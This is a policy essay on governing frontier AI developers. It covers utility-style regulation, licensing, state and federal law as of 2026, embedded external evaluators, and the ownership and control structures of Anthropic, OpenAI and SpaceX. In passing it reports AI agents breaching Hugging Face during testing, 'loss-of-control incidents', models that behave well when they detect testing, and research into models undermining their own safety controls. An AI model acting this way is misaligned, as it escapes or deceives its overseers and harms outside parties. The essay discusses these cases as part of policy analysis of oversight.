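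Suppose the developer needs more capacity. It could spend $5 billion a year on engineers who make its models run more efficiently, or build $20 billion of data centres that wear out evenly over five years. In the first year, the data centres would cost $4 billion in wear and $1.4 billion for capital at 7%, a total of $5.4 billion. The engineers would cost less, but the company earns no profit on their wages, while the data centres would bring in $400 million more than investors require. The company would therefore build the data centres, and its customers would pay $5.8 billion instead of $5 billion.

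A formula that pays a return on capital leads an electricity company to build a few unnecessary power stations. An AI developer would add computing capacity, which it could use for larger training runs. A government that wanted to slow AI development would then be paying the company to buy equipment that could speed it up. The formula would also encourage developers to buy computers they now rent, since rent counts as an operating cost and earns no return.

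Regulators can limit overbuilding by excluding equipment that customers don't need when they calculate a company's allowed profit, although an AI developer could usually say that its spare chips were for research. They can also cap prices, as Britain did when it privatised British Telecom in 1984. Suppose a regulator makes an AI developer cut its prices by 20% a year. If the company's costs fall by 30%, it keeps the difference, so it has a reason to cut costs. But the regulator has to predict how fast costs will fall, and in AI even a small error, repeated for several years, could bankrupt the company or leave it with enormous profits.

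### Proposals for AI utilities

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose applying parts of utility law to AI. They describe AI as a series of linked industries, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, with a few companies dominating some of them. A cloud company that also develops models can favour its own models over a competitor's. Their remedies include separating these businesses, requiring companies to treat customers equally and creating publicly run alternatives.

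Representative Pramila Jayapal released the National AI Charter Act as a framework on 1 October 2026 and has not yet introduced it as a bill. It would require AI companies to hold a public charter, modelled on the oversight of national banks, and to renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and its executives would have to certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

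Separating models from infrastructure would make the utility formula hard to apply. A developer that owned no data centres would have little capital, so even a high rate of return would produce almost no profit. The infrastructure company would then have the incentive to overbuild. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is not yet clear which businesses would have to break up.

Governments usually regulate utilities because competition is impossible or wasteful, but several AI developers now sell similar products. Controlling their prices could discourage new companies from entering. This objection is much weaker under OGI-1, because the government itself would create the monopoly. If AGI Corp held the only licence, price control might be its customers' main protection.

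A duty to serve is more troubling because an AI developer, unlike an electricity company, may have good reasons to refuse customers based on what they plan to do, such as carry out a cyberattack. The law could make exceptions for safety, but the government and the company would then argue about their scope, much as the government and Anthropic did over Claude's military use. A price commission would also be the wrong body to judge catastrophic risks. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees the safety of nuclear power while other regulators deal with prices.

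### The law at the end of 2026

No law yet treats frontier developers as utilities. The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger enforcement powers than any other law written specifically for AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw one from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about eleven days' revenue. The Commission cannot order a laboratory in California to stop training, and it has much less power over a model that the developer uses only internally.

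California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is about 12 minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its average of about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will set a 72-hour reporting deadline and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

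Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and California added laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors. States can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 loss-of-control incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during the summer. Lawsuits can force a company to disclose documents and may end in a court order, so they could matter more than the fines.

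The federal government relies on voluntary promises. In June President Trump set up a voluntary process for officials to examine frontier models before release. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, create internal teams to check the monitoring, hire independent external auditors, and have a committee of independent directors oversee both. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts, though Trump called it "morally binding".

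Officials and the companies set dates for some of these promises on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company must form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" hold the board committees' first reviews by that date too. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, whose audits and risk evaluations depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state.

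Some of these promises might become enforceable indirectly. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and it is already investigating several AI companies. A developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls would be taking a legal risk. If it were publicly traded, investors could also sue it for misleading them. This is a modest point in OGI's favour, because a private company has fewer investors who could sue over its safety claims. Cooperation between companies also carries antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

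The November elections made federal legislation more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, though they will share power with a Republican president. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require audits and incident reports and, as introduced, would prevent states from adding new duties of the same kind. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-author has not agreed. Depending on the outcome, the state laws could add to a federal minimum or become partly irrelevant.

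### What a licence would add

Several proposals would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. They differ mainly in what someone must prove first.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds for stopping a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
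| National AI Charter Act | Federal authorities | No approval for a high-risk system |

Anthropic's draft also requires that the risk come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Senate negotiators had their own draft in September, which combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

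Only the charter proposal is a licensing regime, in which a company must show that its system is safe enough before it may proceed. Under the other proposals, a company may proceed unless the government finds a serious danger. The difference matters most when nobody is sure whether a system is safe. Suppose tests leave officials uncertain about 20 models, two of which are dangerous. If officials must prove an imminent risk, all 20 will probably go ahead. Under licensing, no model can go ahead until its company resolves the doubts, so the public avoids the two dangerous models but waits longer for the 18 safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the two could do.

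A licence can also carry conditions, such as secure storage of weights or a safety specialist on the board, and the government can withdraw it if the company breaks them. But approval before release could still come too late. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cover a model's development, internal use and deployment. A good licensing law would need to cover all three, perhaps with separate approvals for large training runs and for internal use.

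Investors would worry about whether a company's charter would be renewed. Investors who want a 10% return would value a company with steady profits of $100 billion a year at $1 trillion, and about $386 billion of that value comes from profits more than ten years away. If they saw a one-in-four chance that Congress would refuse to renew the charter after ten years, they would pay roughly $96 billion less for the company. Setting fixed conditions for renewal would reduce this loss, as would leaving the decision to an independent agency. Giving the decision to Congress would invite lobbying by the company and political threats against it.

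### Why rules arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them more than five years after its proposal. If AI capabilities doubled every six months, they would grow sixteenfold during even a two-year legislative process.

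Rules written in haste can also leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new model during the months when people know least about it. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, about a sixth of Anthropic's average daily revenue.

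The embedded officials and regular meetings that Bostrom proposes would let the government act much faster than it could through legislation. In the earlier example, an official who could act within two weeks would face systems only about 6% more capable than those she had last examined. This seems the right response to the delay, provided that the official knows enough to recognise a danger and has the legal power to stop it.

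President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and of excessive regulation. Its members include Vice President Vance and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary who tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force resembles the group of senior officials that Bostrom suggests, but it mainly coordinates and advises. A company that had recently sued one of its members might also hesitate to tell it everything.

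Clayton may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules under the securities regulator's supervision. Such a body could update a standard much faster than Congress and would know the technology well. But without a government agency able to reject its rules and punish its failures, the industry would control its own regulator from the start.

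Clayton has also cited the Federal Reserve as a model. Bank supervisors work closely with large banks, read their internal documents and can demand changes without waiting for a new law. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite this supervision. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings open when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks, and had not forced it to fix the problems in time. Officials inside AGI Corp would need a more definite power, such as the power to pause a training run for a few days while their superiors decided what to do. They would also need to change posts before they became too close to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant for this reason.

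### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Earlier testing often began shortly before release, a weakness this access is meant to address. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators who can follow its training and see how staff respond to warnings are more likely to find such problems.

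Anthropic began giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in October. METR will publish its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. That is easy to arrange for a few specialists today but would become harder if OGI succeeded and pension and index funds everywhere held AGI Corp's stock.

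A more immediate problem is that the METR team has only six people. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* doubted that they could audit a frontier laboratory, because they would have to read an enormous volume of material while designing their own tests. He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. His firm works in security and may favour more auditing, but the team's small size supports his doubt.

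OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

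The assessors have less access than an employee. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the scheme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

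Employees may be reluctant to speak even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful, and evaluators depend on them to learn where to look.

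Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratories create a further conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. In a similar case, the auditing firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that concealed Enron's losses. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

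The evaluators can publish what they find, and Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work. But these agreements give them no authority to delay a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect development decisions. Bostrom's officials would have the government authority that the evaluators lack. Anthropic's draft bill would connect the evaluators' technical skill to that authority by requiring registered evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

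The evaluators would still have a reason to be cautious if the company chose them and could decline to renew their contracts. A public body could choose them instead and pay them from a levy on developers, much as fees from nuclear operators fund most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work. A 0.1% levy would raise about $44 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its average revenue for 2026. That would pay for nearly 150 evaluators at $300,000 each, instead of six.

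## Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX compared with the proposal

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are the existing companies most like Bostrom's AGI Corp, because all three have private owners and have sold shares on an enormous scale. Their ordinary shareholders have little or no say in who the directors are, and the directors decide what to do if evaluators warn them about a dangerous model.

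### Anthropic's listing

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first specialist developer of leading AI models to list its shares. The day before, it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold 956 million of them, and its seven co-founders sold the rest, each selling about 3.4 million shares for around $280 million. Anthropic confirmed when the offering closed that the banks running the sale had also used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

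Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the Nasdaq and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day* reports that they closed at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. About a dozen protesters stood outside, chanting "Why you doing IPO? This AI bubble's about to blow!" Other critics accuse Anthropic of using its safety message as cover while it releases increasingly powerful models.

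Investors who bought the 980 million shares at the offering price had gained about $13.9 billion by the close, so it mattered who could buy at that price. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets*, brokers could take orders from individuals in fifteen countries: the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. About a tenth of the world's people live in these countries. India was not on the list, but Indians could buy shares once trading began.

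Customers of the British broker Hargreaves Lansdown (2026) could apply for shares with as little as £250. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for individuals. The full 20% would be 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion at the offering price, or about $19 for each inhabitant of the fifteen countries.

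Most applicants probably received fewer shares than they wanted. Two days before the listing, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic approaches final IPO hurdle after tech stocks churn*. A company can also have reasons to welcome small investors. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook calls their money "less sensitive to price" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*).

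Some large investors announced what they hoped to buy, including the investment firm Altimeter Capital, which wanted $5 billion of stock, about 6% of the basic offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* (2026) stresses that an order did not guarantee any shares. Sovereign wealth funds were already among Anthropic's investors. The seven technology companies that privately bought $26 billion of non-voting stock received about 313 million shares, nearly a third of the number in the basic offering.

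Many more people will own Anthropic indirectly if it joins the S&P 500, because index funds must then buy it for their customers. By late November neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had joined.

### The five share classes

Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
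| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners, Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The seven founders each have one vote on how to use their class F share, and the majority directs all 50.1% of the votes it carries, so any four can decide a general ballot. Each founder also has another 1.6% of the votes from class A shares, according to Financial Express. When all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes. Their class A holdings, including stock options, come to roughly 9% of the company.

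The founders' 50.1% of the votes does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, and new shares cannot dilute it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Bostrom's proposal allows dilution. In the earlier example of AGI Corp, the C shares have a third of the votes, which would fall to a quarter if the company doubled the number of A shares to raise money. At Anthropic, new shares dilute only the public's votes. The business partners will also dilute those votes as they sell their class N shares, which generally become class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer.

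Employees receive class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his newsletter thezvi. The people who have given up the most money therefore have the most say on those special matters.

Charities have a large claim on Anthropic's profits, as Bostrom would like. The Public Benefit Fund is to receive 5% of the shares, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Those shares were worth about $87 billion at the first day's closing price. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would add around 7% of the company. But charities have almost no part in running Anthropic. The fund has no votes, and chief executive Dario Amodei holds irrevocable rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to charitable funds.

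The Long-Term Benefit Trust is to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Neil Shah, a global health leader, chairs it. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules. According to Reuters, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee that nominates directors. Most listed companies must fill that committee with independent directors. Anthropic has also created a board committee on safety and risk, whose first members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

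### If shareholders, founders and trust disagree

Suppose public investors want Anthropic to publish a yearly account of its most dangerous test results, and the founders object. Even if every other shareholder supported the proposal, it would lose by 39% to 61%.

The trust has a better chance against the founders. If the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider unsafe, the trustees can replace the directors they elected with people who will stop the release, and the founders cannot use the class F share to vote those directors out. Public shareholders could not affect the outcome.

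The founders and the trust could each block a takeover. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, a merger generally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors could reject it in the board vote, and the founders could reject it in the shareholder vote. The other shareholders could not force a sale or prevent one that the founders and directors wanted.

Delaware lets investors sue if they think the directors of a listed public benefit corporation have neglected its public purpose, provided that together they own at least 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, about 20,600 shares would have been enough. A charity or a foreign government could easily buy that many, though winning the case would be much harder.

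The trust could lose its power over the board if the rules that grant it were changed. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust could therefore win a dispute with the founders and then lose its powers, unless enough employees took its side. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone not committed to its mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, but the new holder could choose directors who interpret them loosely.

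The founders' control can end. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then cancels the class F and class E shares without paying for them. Until then, the founders keep their full voting power however few of them are left, so two of three remaining founders could direct 50.1% of the votes.

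This change would give public shareholders only limited control, because the trust would still elect most directors. The directors would also serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. If the board had nine directors and the trust chose five, investors might need three annual meetings to fill the other four seats, and the trust's five directors could still outvote those four.

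### What investors learn about the cost of safety

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may delay or give up business opportunities for the sake of its mission. It adds that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Investors who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to claim later that a costly safety decision had surprised them.

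A single decision of that kind might cost little for a company of Anthropic's size. Its revenue was about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it delayed by three months a model that would have brought in a tenth of that, it would lose $1.7 billion in revenue, or 0.1% of the company's value after its first day of trading. The loss could be far greater if customers moved permanently to a competitor, so caution costs Anthropic least when it is ahead.

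Mowshowitz doubts that the company told investors enough about its willingness to bear such costs. In his reading, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most AI alignment problems as routine. Anthropic presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, and tells investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. These statements are consistent with each other, and they suggest that Anthropic's founders would use their freedom from shareholders mainly for smaller sacrifices and would not drop out of the race on their own.

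In its risk section, which runs to about 94 pages, Anthropic warns that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against. This is a problem for the liability scheme that a commenter proposed to Bostrom, which relied on compulsory insurance. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so if a disaster caused more damage than the company could pay for, the victims would bear the rest.

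### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with no owners to pay. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take outside investment but limited each investor's return. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit, which continued to control the business.

The nonprofit's directors used that control in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

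OpenAI's case is the best available evidence of how Anthropic's trust might fare in a conflict with the founders. OpenAI's directors had every legal power they needed and still lost, because the staff could take the company's expertise elsewhere. Anthropic's employees also own stock and work for the founders every day, and unlike OpenAI's, they have a formal vote on some matters. They might side with the trust if they thought a model was truly dangerous, but the trustees should probably not count on that if the employees joined because of the founders.

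In December 2024 OpenAI proposed becoming a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, it decided that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

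The attorneys general attached conditions that resemble the stronger charter Bostrom wants:

- The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- A safety committee of the foundation can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
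- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, though he can observe its board meetings.

On paper, the safety committee has a more direct power than Anthropic's trust, which would have to change directors before it could stop a release. The second condition also goes further than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which only requires directors to balance competing interests. The weakness is that the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors at the time of the conversion. The attorneys general required the foundation to have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board within a year, but two directors cannot outvote the rest.

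The conversion also removed the limits on investors' returns. Suppose, for illustration, that the old limits had entitled investors to $500 billion in total before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out *V* billion dollars, the nonprofit would have received *V* − 500 under the old rules and 0.26*V* under the new ones. The two amounts are equal when

*V* = 500 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 676.

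If OpenAI paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing before and would now receive $104 billion. If it paid out $3 trillion, the nonprofit's share would fall from $2.5 trillion to $780 billion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and much worse if AGI makes it as valuable as its founders once imagined. The nonprofit would recover some of the difference through additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

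New investment also reduces the foundation's stake in OpenAI. The $110 billion round of February 2026 valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. If the round diluted every owner equally, it cut the foundation's stake from 26% to about 23%. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that stake would be worth around $280 billion. The foundation keeps its power to appoint the directors even as its stake shrinks.

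Altman has said OpenAI delayed its IPO, now planned for 2027, to address safety concerns, according to BusinessToday. The company's difficulty finding buyers for its latest private round suggests another reason, although both could be true.

### SpaceX and its founder

SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company led by Elon Musk, bought xAI in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX listed its shares in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and was worth around $1.95 trillion by Anthropic's first day of trading. Each SpaceX share covers the rocket, satellite internet and AI businesses together, so shareholders cannot invest in the AI business alone.

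Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. According to regulatory filings from before the merger, he held about 42% of the shares and 79% of the votes. The merger and the listing could not have ended his voting majority. Even if they had diluted his votes in proportion to the new shares and he had received none of those shares, he would still have had about 60%. The true figure is probably higher, because he was also a major shareholder in xAI.

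SpaceX has nothing like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. xAI was once a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024, and SpaceX is an ordinary company. Musk can elect SpaceX's whole board by himself, whereas at Anthropic the trust chooses most of the board, and four founders have to agree before they can use their majority.

SpaceX may be the best protected of the three against its own government. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump suggested cancelling federal contracts with Musk's companies, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon urged him to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act. Neither happened. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts and found most too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic without losing access to AI because it had other suppliers,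 but it had no comparable substitute for SpaceX's rockets.

This protection might not extend to AGI. The government left SpaceX alone because it needed the company to keep operating, and Musk had briefly threatened to withdraw the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. A government that could run an AGI system without the company's staff would have less to fear from such a threat.

### Bostrom's provisions

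| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ownership | Listed, with sales to individuals in 15 countries | Private, with invited investors and a charity | Listed |
| Dispersed votes | Founders have 50.1% of general votes | Foundation appoints the board | Musk has a majority |
| Stronger charter | Trust elects most directors | Safety committee can halt a release | None |
| Protection from seizure | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Ordinary law, and the government's need for rockets |
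| Special regulation | Voluntary accord | Voluntary accord, attorneys general's conditions | Voluntary accord, and licences for rockets and satellites |

Anthropic and SpaceX come closest to Bostrom's idea of ownership, although their IPOs excluded buyers from mainland China and Hong Kong. OpenAI is less open but has the most specific safety provisions. None of the three has the promise against seizure that Bostrom wants from the host government.

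The three companies are most alike in how concentrated their votes are. In each, fewer than a dozen people, either founders or directors of a foundation, can usually decide a vote. Bostrom's model allows founders extra votes, but he hopes for a much wider spread of influence.

### What ordinary shareholders have achieved

Shareholders of American companies can propose resolutions for the annual meeting. These are usually advisory, so directors may ignore one that passes. Trade unions, investment firms and activist groups have used them to ask technology companies about AI.

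| Company | Year | What the resolution asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |
| Apple | 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37% |
| Microsoft | 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | 36% |
| Alphabet | 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | 18% |
| Meta | 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | 17% |
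| Amazon | 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |

All of the resolutions failed. The low results at Alphabet and Meta partly reflect their founders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta. If he opposed the resolution and everyone voted, the 17% in favour came from the other 39%, so about 44% of those votes supported it. The same calculation gives 37% at Alphabet, where two founders have about 51% of the votes. Outside investors at Meta and Alphabet seem to have supported AI disclosure about as much as those at Apple and Netflix.

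A resolution with the same 44% support among Anthropic's outside shareholders would also receive only 17% of all votes, because the founders together hold 61%. But the resolutions at Alphabet and Meta would have failed even if only outside investors had voted, and they were modest requests, mostly for reports. These votes don't suggest that shareholders would vote to stop a profitable model.

Small shareholders may find it hard to propose anything. Under the US securities regulator's 2020 rules, someone with $2,000 of stock must hold it for three years before making a proposal, so someone who bought that much in Anthropic's IPO would have to wait until November 2029. With $25,000 of stock, one year is enough. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, passed a law in 2025 that lets many listed companies require shareholders to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes before they can make a proposal.

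Even a shareholder resolution that fails can give directors a useful warning. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise policy concerns at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Meta might have paid less, and fewer children might have been harmed, if outside investors had been able to win a vote.

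### The dispute over founder control

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. Founder control lets them turn down profitable work without fear that investors will replace them, and makes it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the company and its technology. Seven people share that control, whereas one person controls SpaceX. Since the founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, they should have less reason than other owners to put profit first, though the remaining fifth of each founder's stake is still worth billions of dollars.

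Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions on military use supports this case. It accepted the risk of heavy losses, and investors with a majority of the votes might have told it to drop the restrictions. But Anthropic was still a private company then, so its refusal does not show how the founders will behave when its shares are publicly traded.

Investors and people worried about AI safety object to founder control for opposite reasons. Investors fear that the founders will sacrifice profits and that nobody can remove them if they make bad decisions. Anthropic itself warns that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Safety critics fear that the founders will sacrifice too little profit. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. He expects the founders' control to last until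 well after AI has overtaken human abilities, by which time the decisions he worries about most would already have been made.

Giving public shareholders the votes would address the investors' objections. It would do little for the safety critics, because votes on the AI resolutions suggest that most shareholders will not even support a request for a report. A stronger trust would help the safety critics more, for example one that could halt a release directly, as OpenAI's safety committee can, and whose powers the founders and employees could not take away.

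Founder control also protects Anthropic from its shareholders less than the founders' voting majority suggests, because the company will need more of the shareholders' money. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, it could raise another $100 billion by selling a stake of about 6%. If investors disliked a safety decision and the share price halved, it would have to sell about 11% to raise the same sum. The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes either way, but they might have to choose between a cautious decision and the computing capacity they had already promised to buy.

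## The objection that this is existing capitalism renamed

Private investors already own Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and governments already regulate them, so some readers doubt that open global investment is a proposal at all. Bostrom partly agrees, calling the model "basically the status quo". Critics often add that companies are the wrong kind of institution to develop AGI, and that calling the present arrangement a governance model helps the companies' current owners. Answering one of these complaints can strengthen another. For example, if Bostrom relies more on familiar institutions, he has to defend more of their faults.

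### Which provisions are new

One commenter read the paper as advice to let the companies do as they like and see what happens. Bostrom answered that governments could still intervene as much as they wanted, but by regulating companies or partnering with them instead of running a project themselves. His answer corrects the commenter's reading, but governments can already do all of this.

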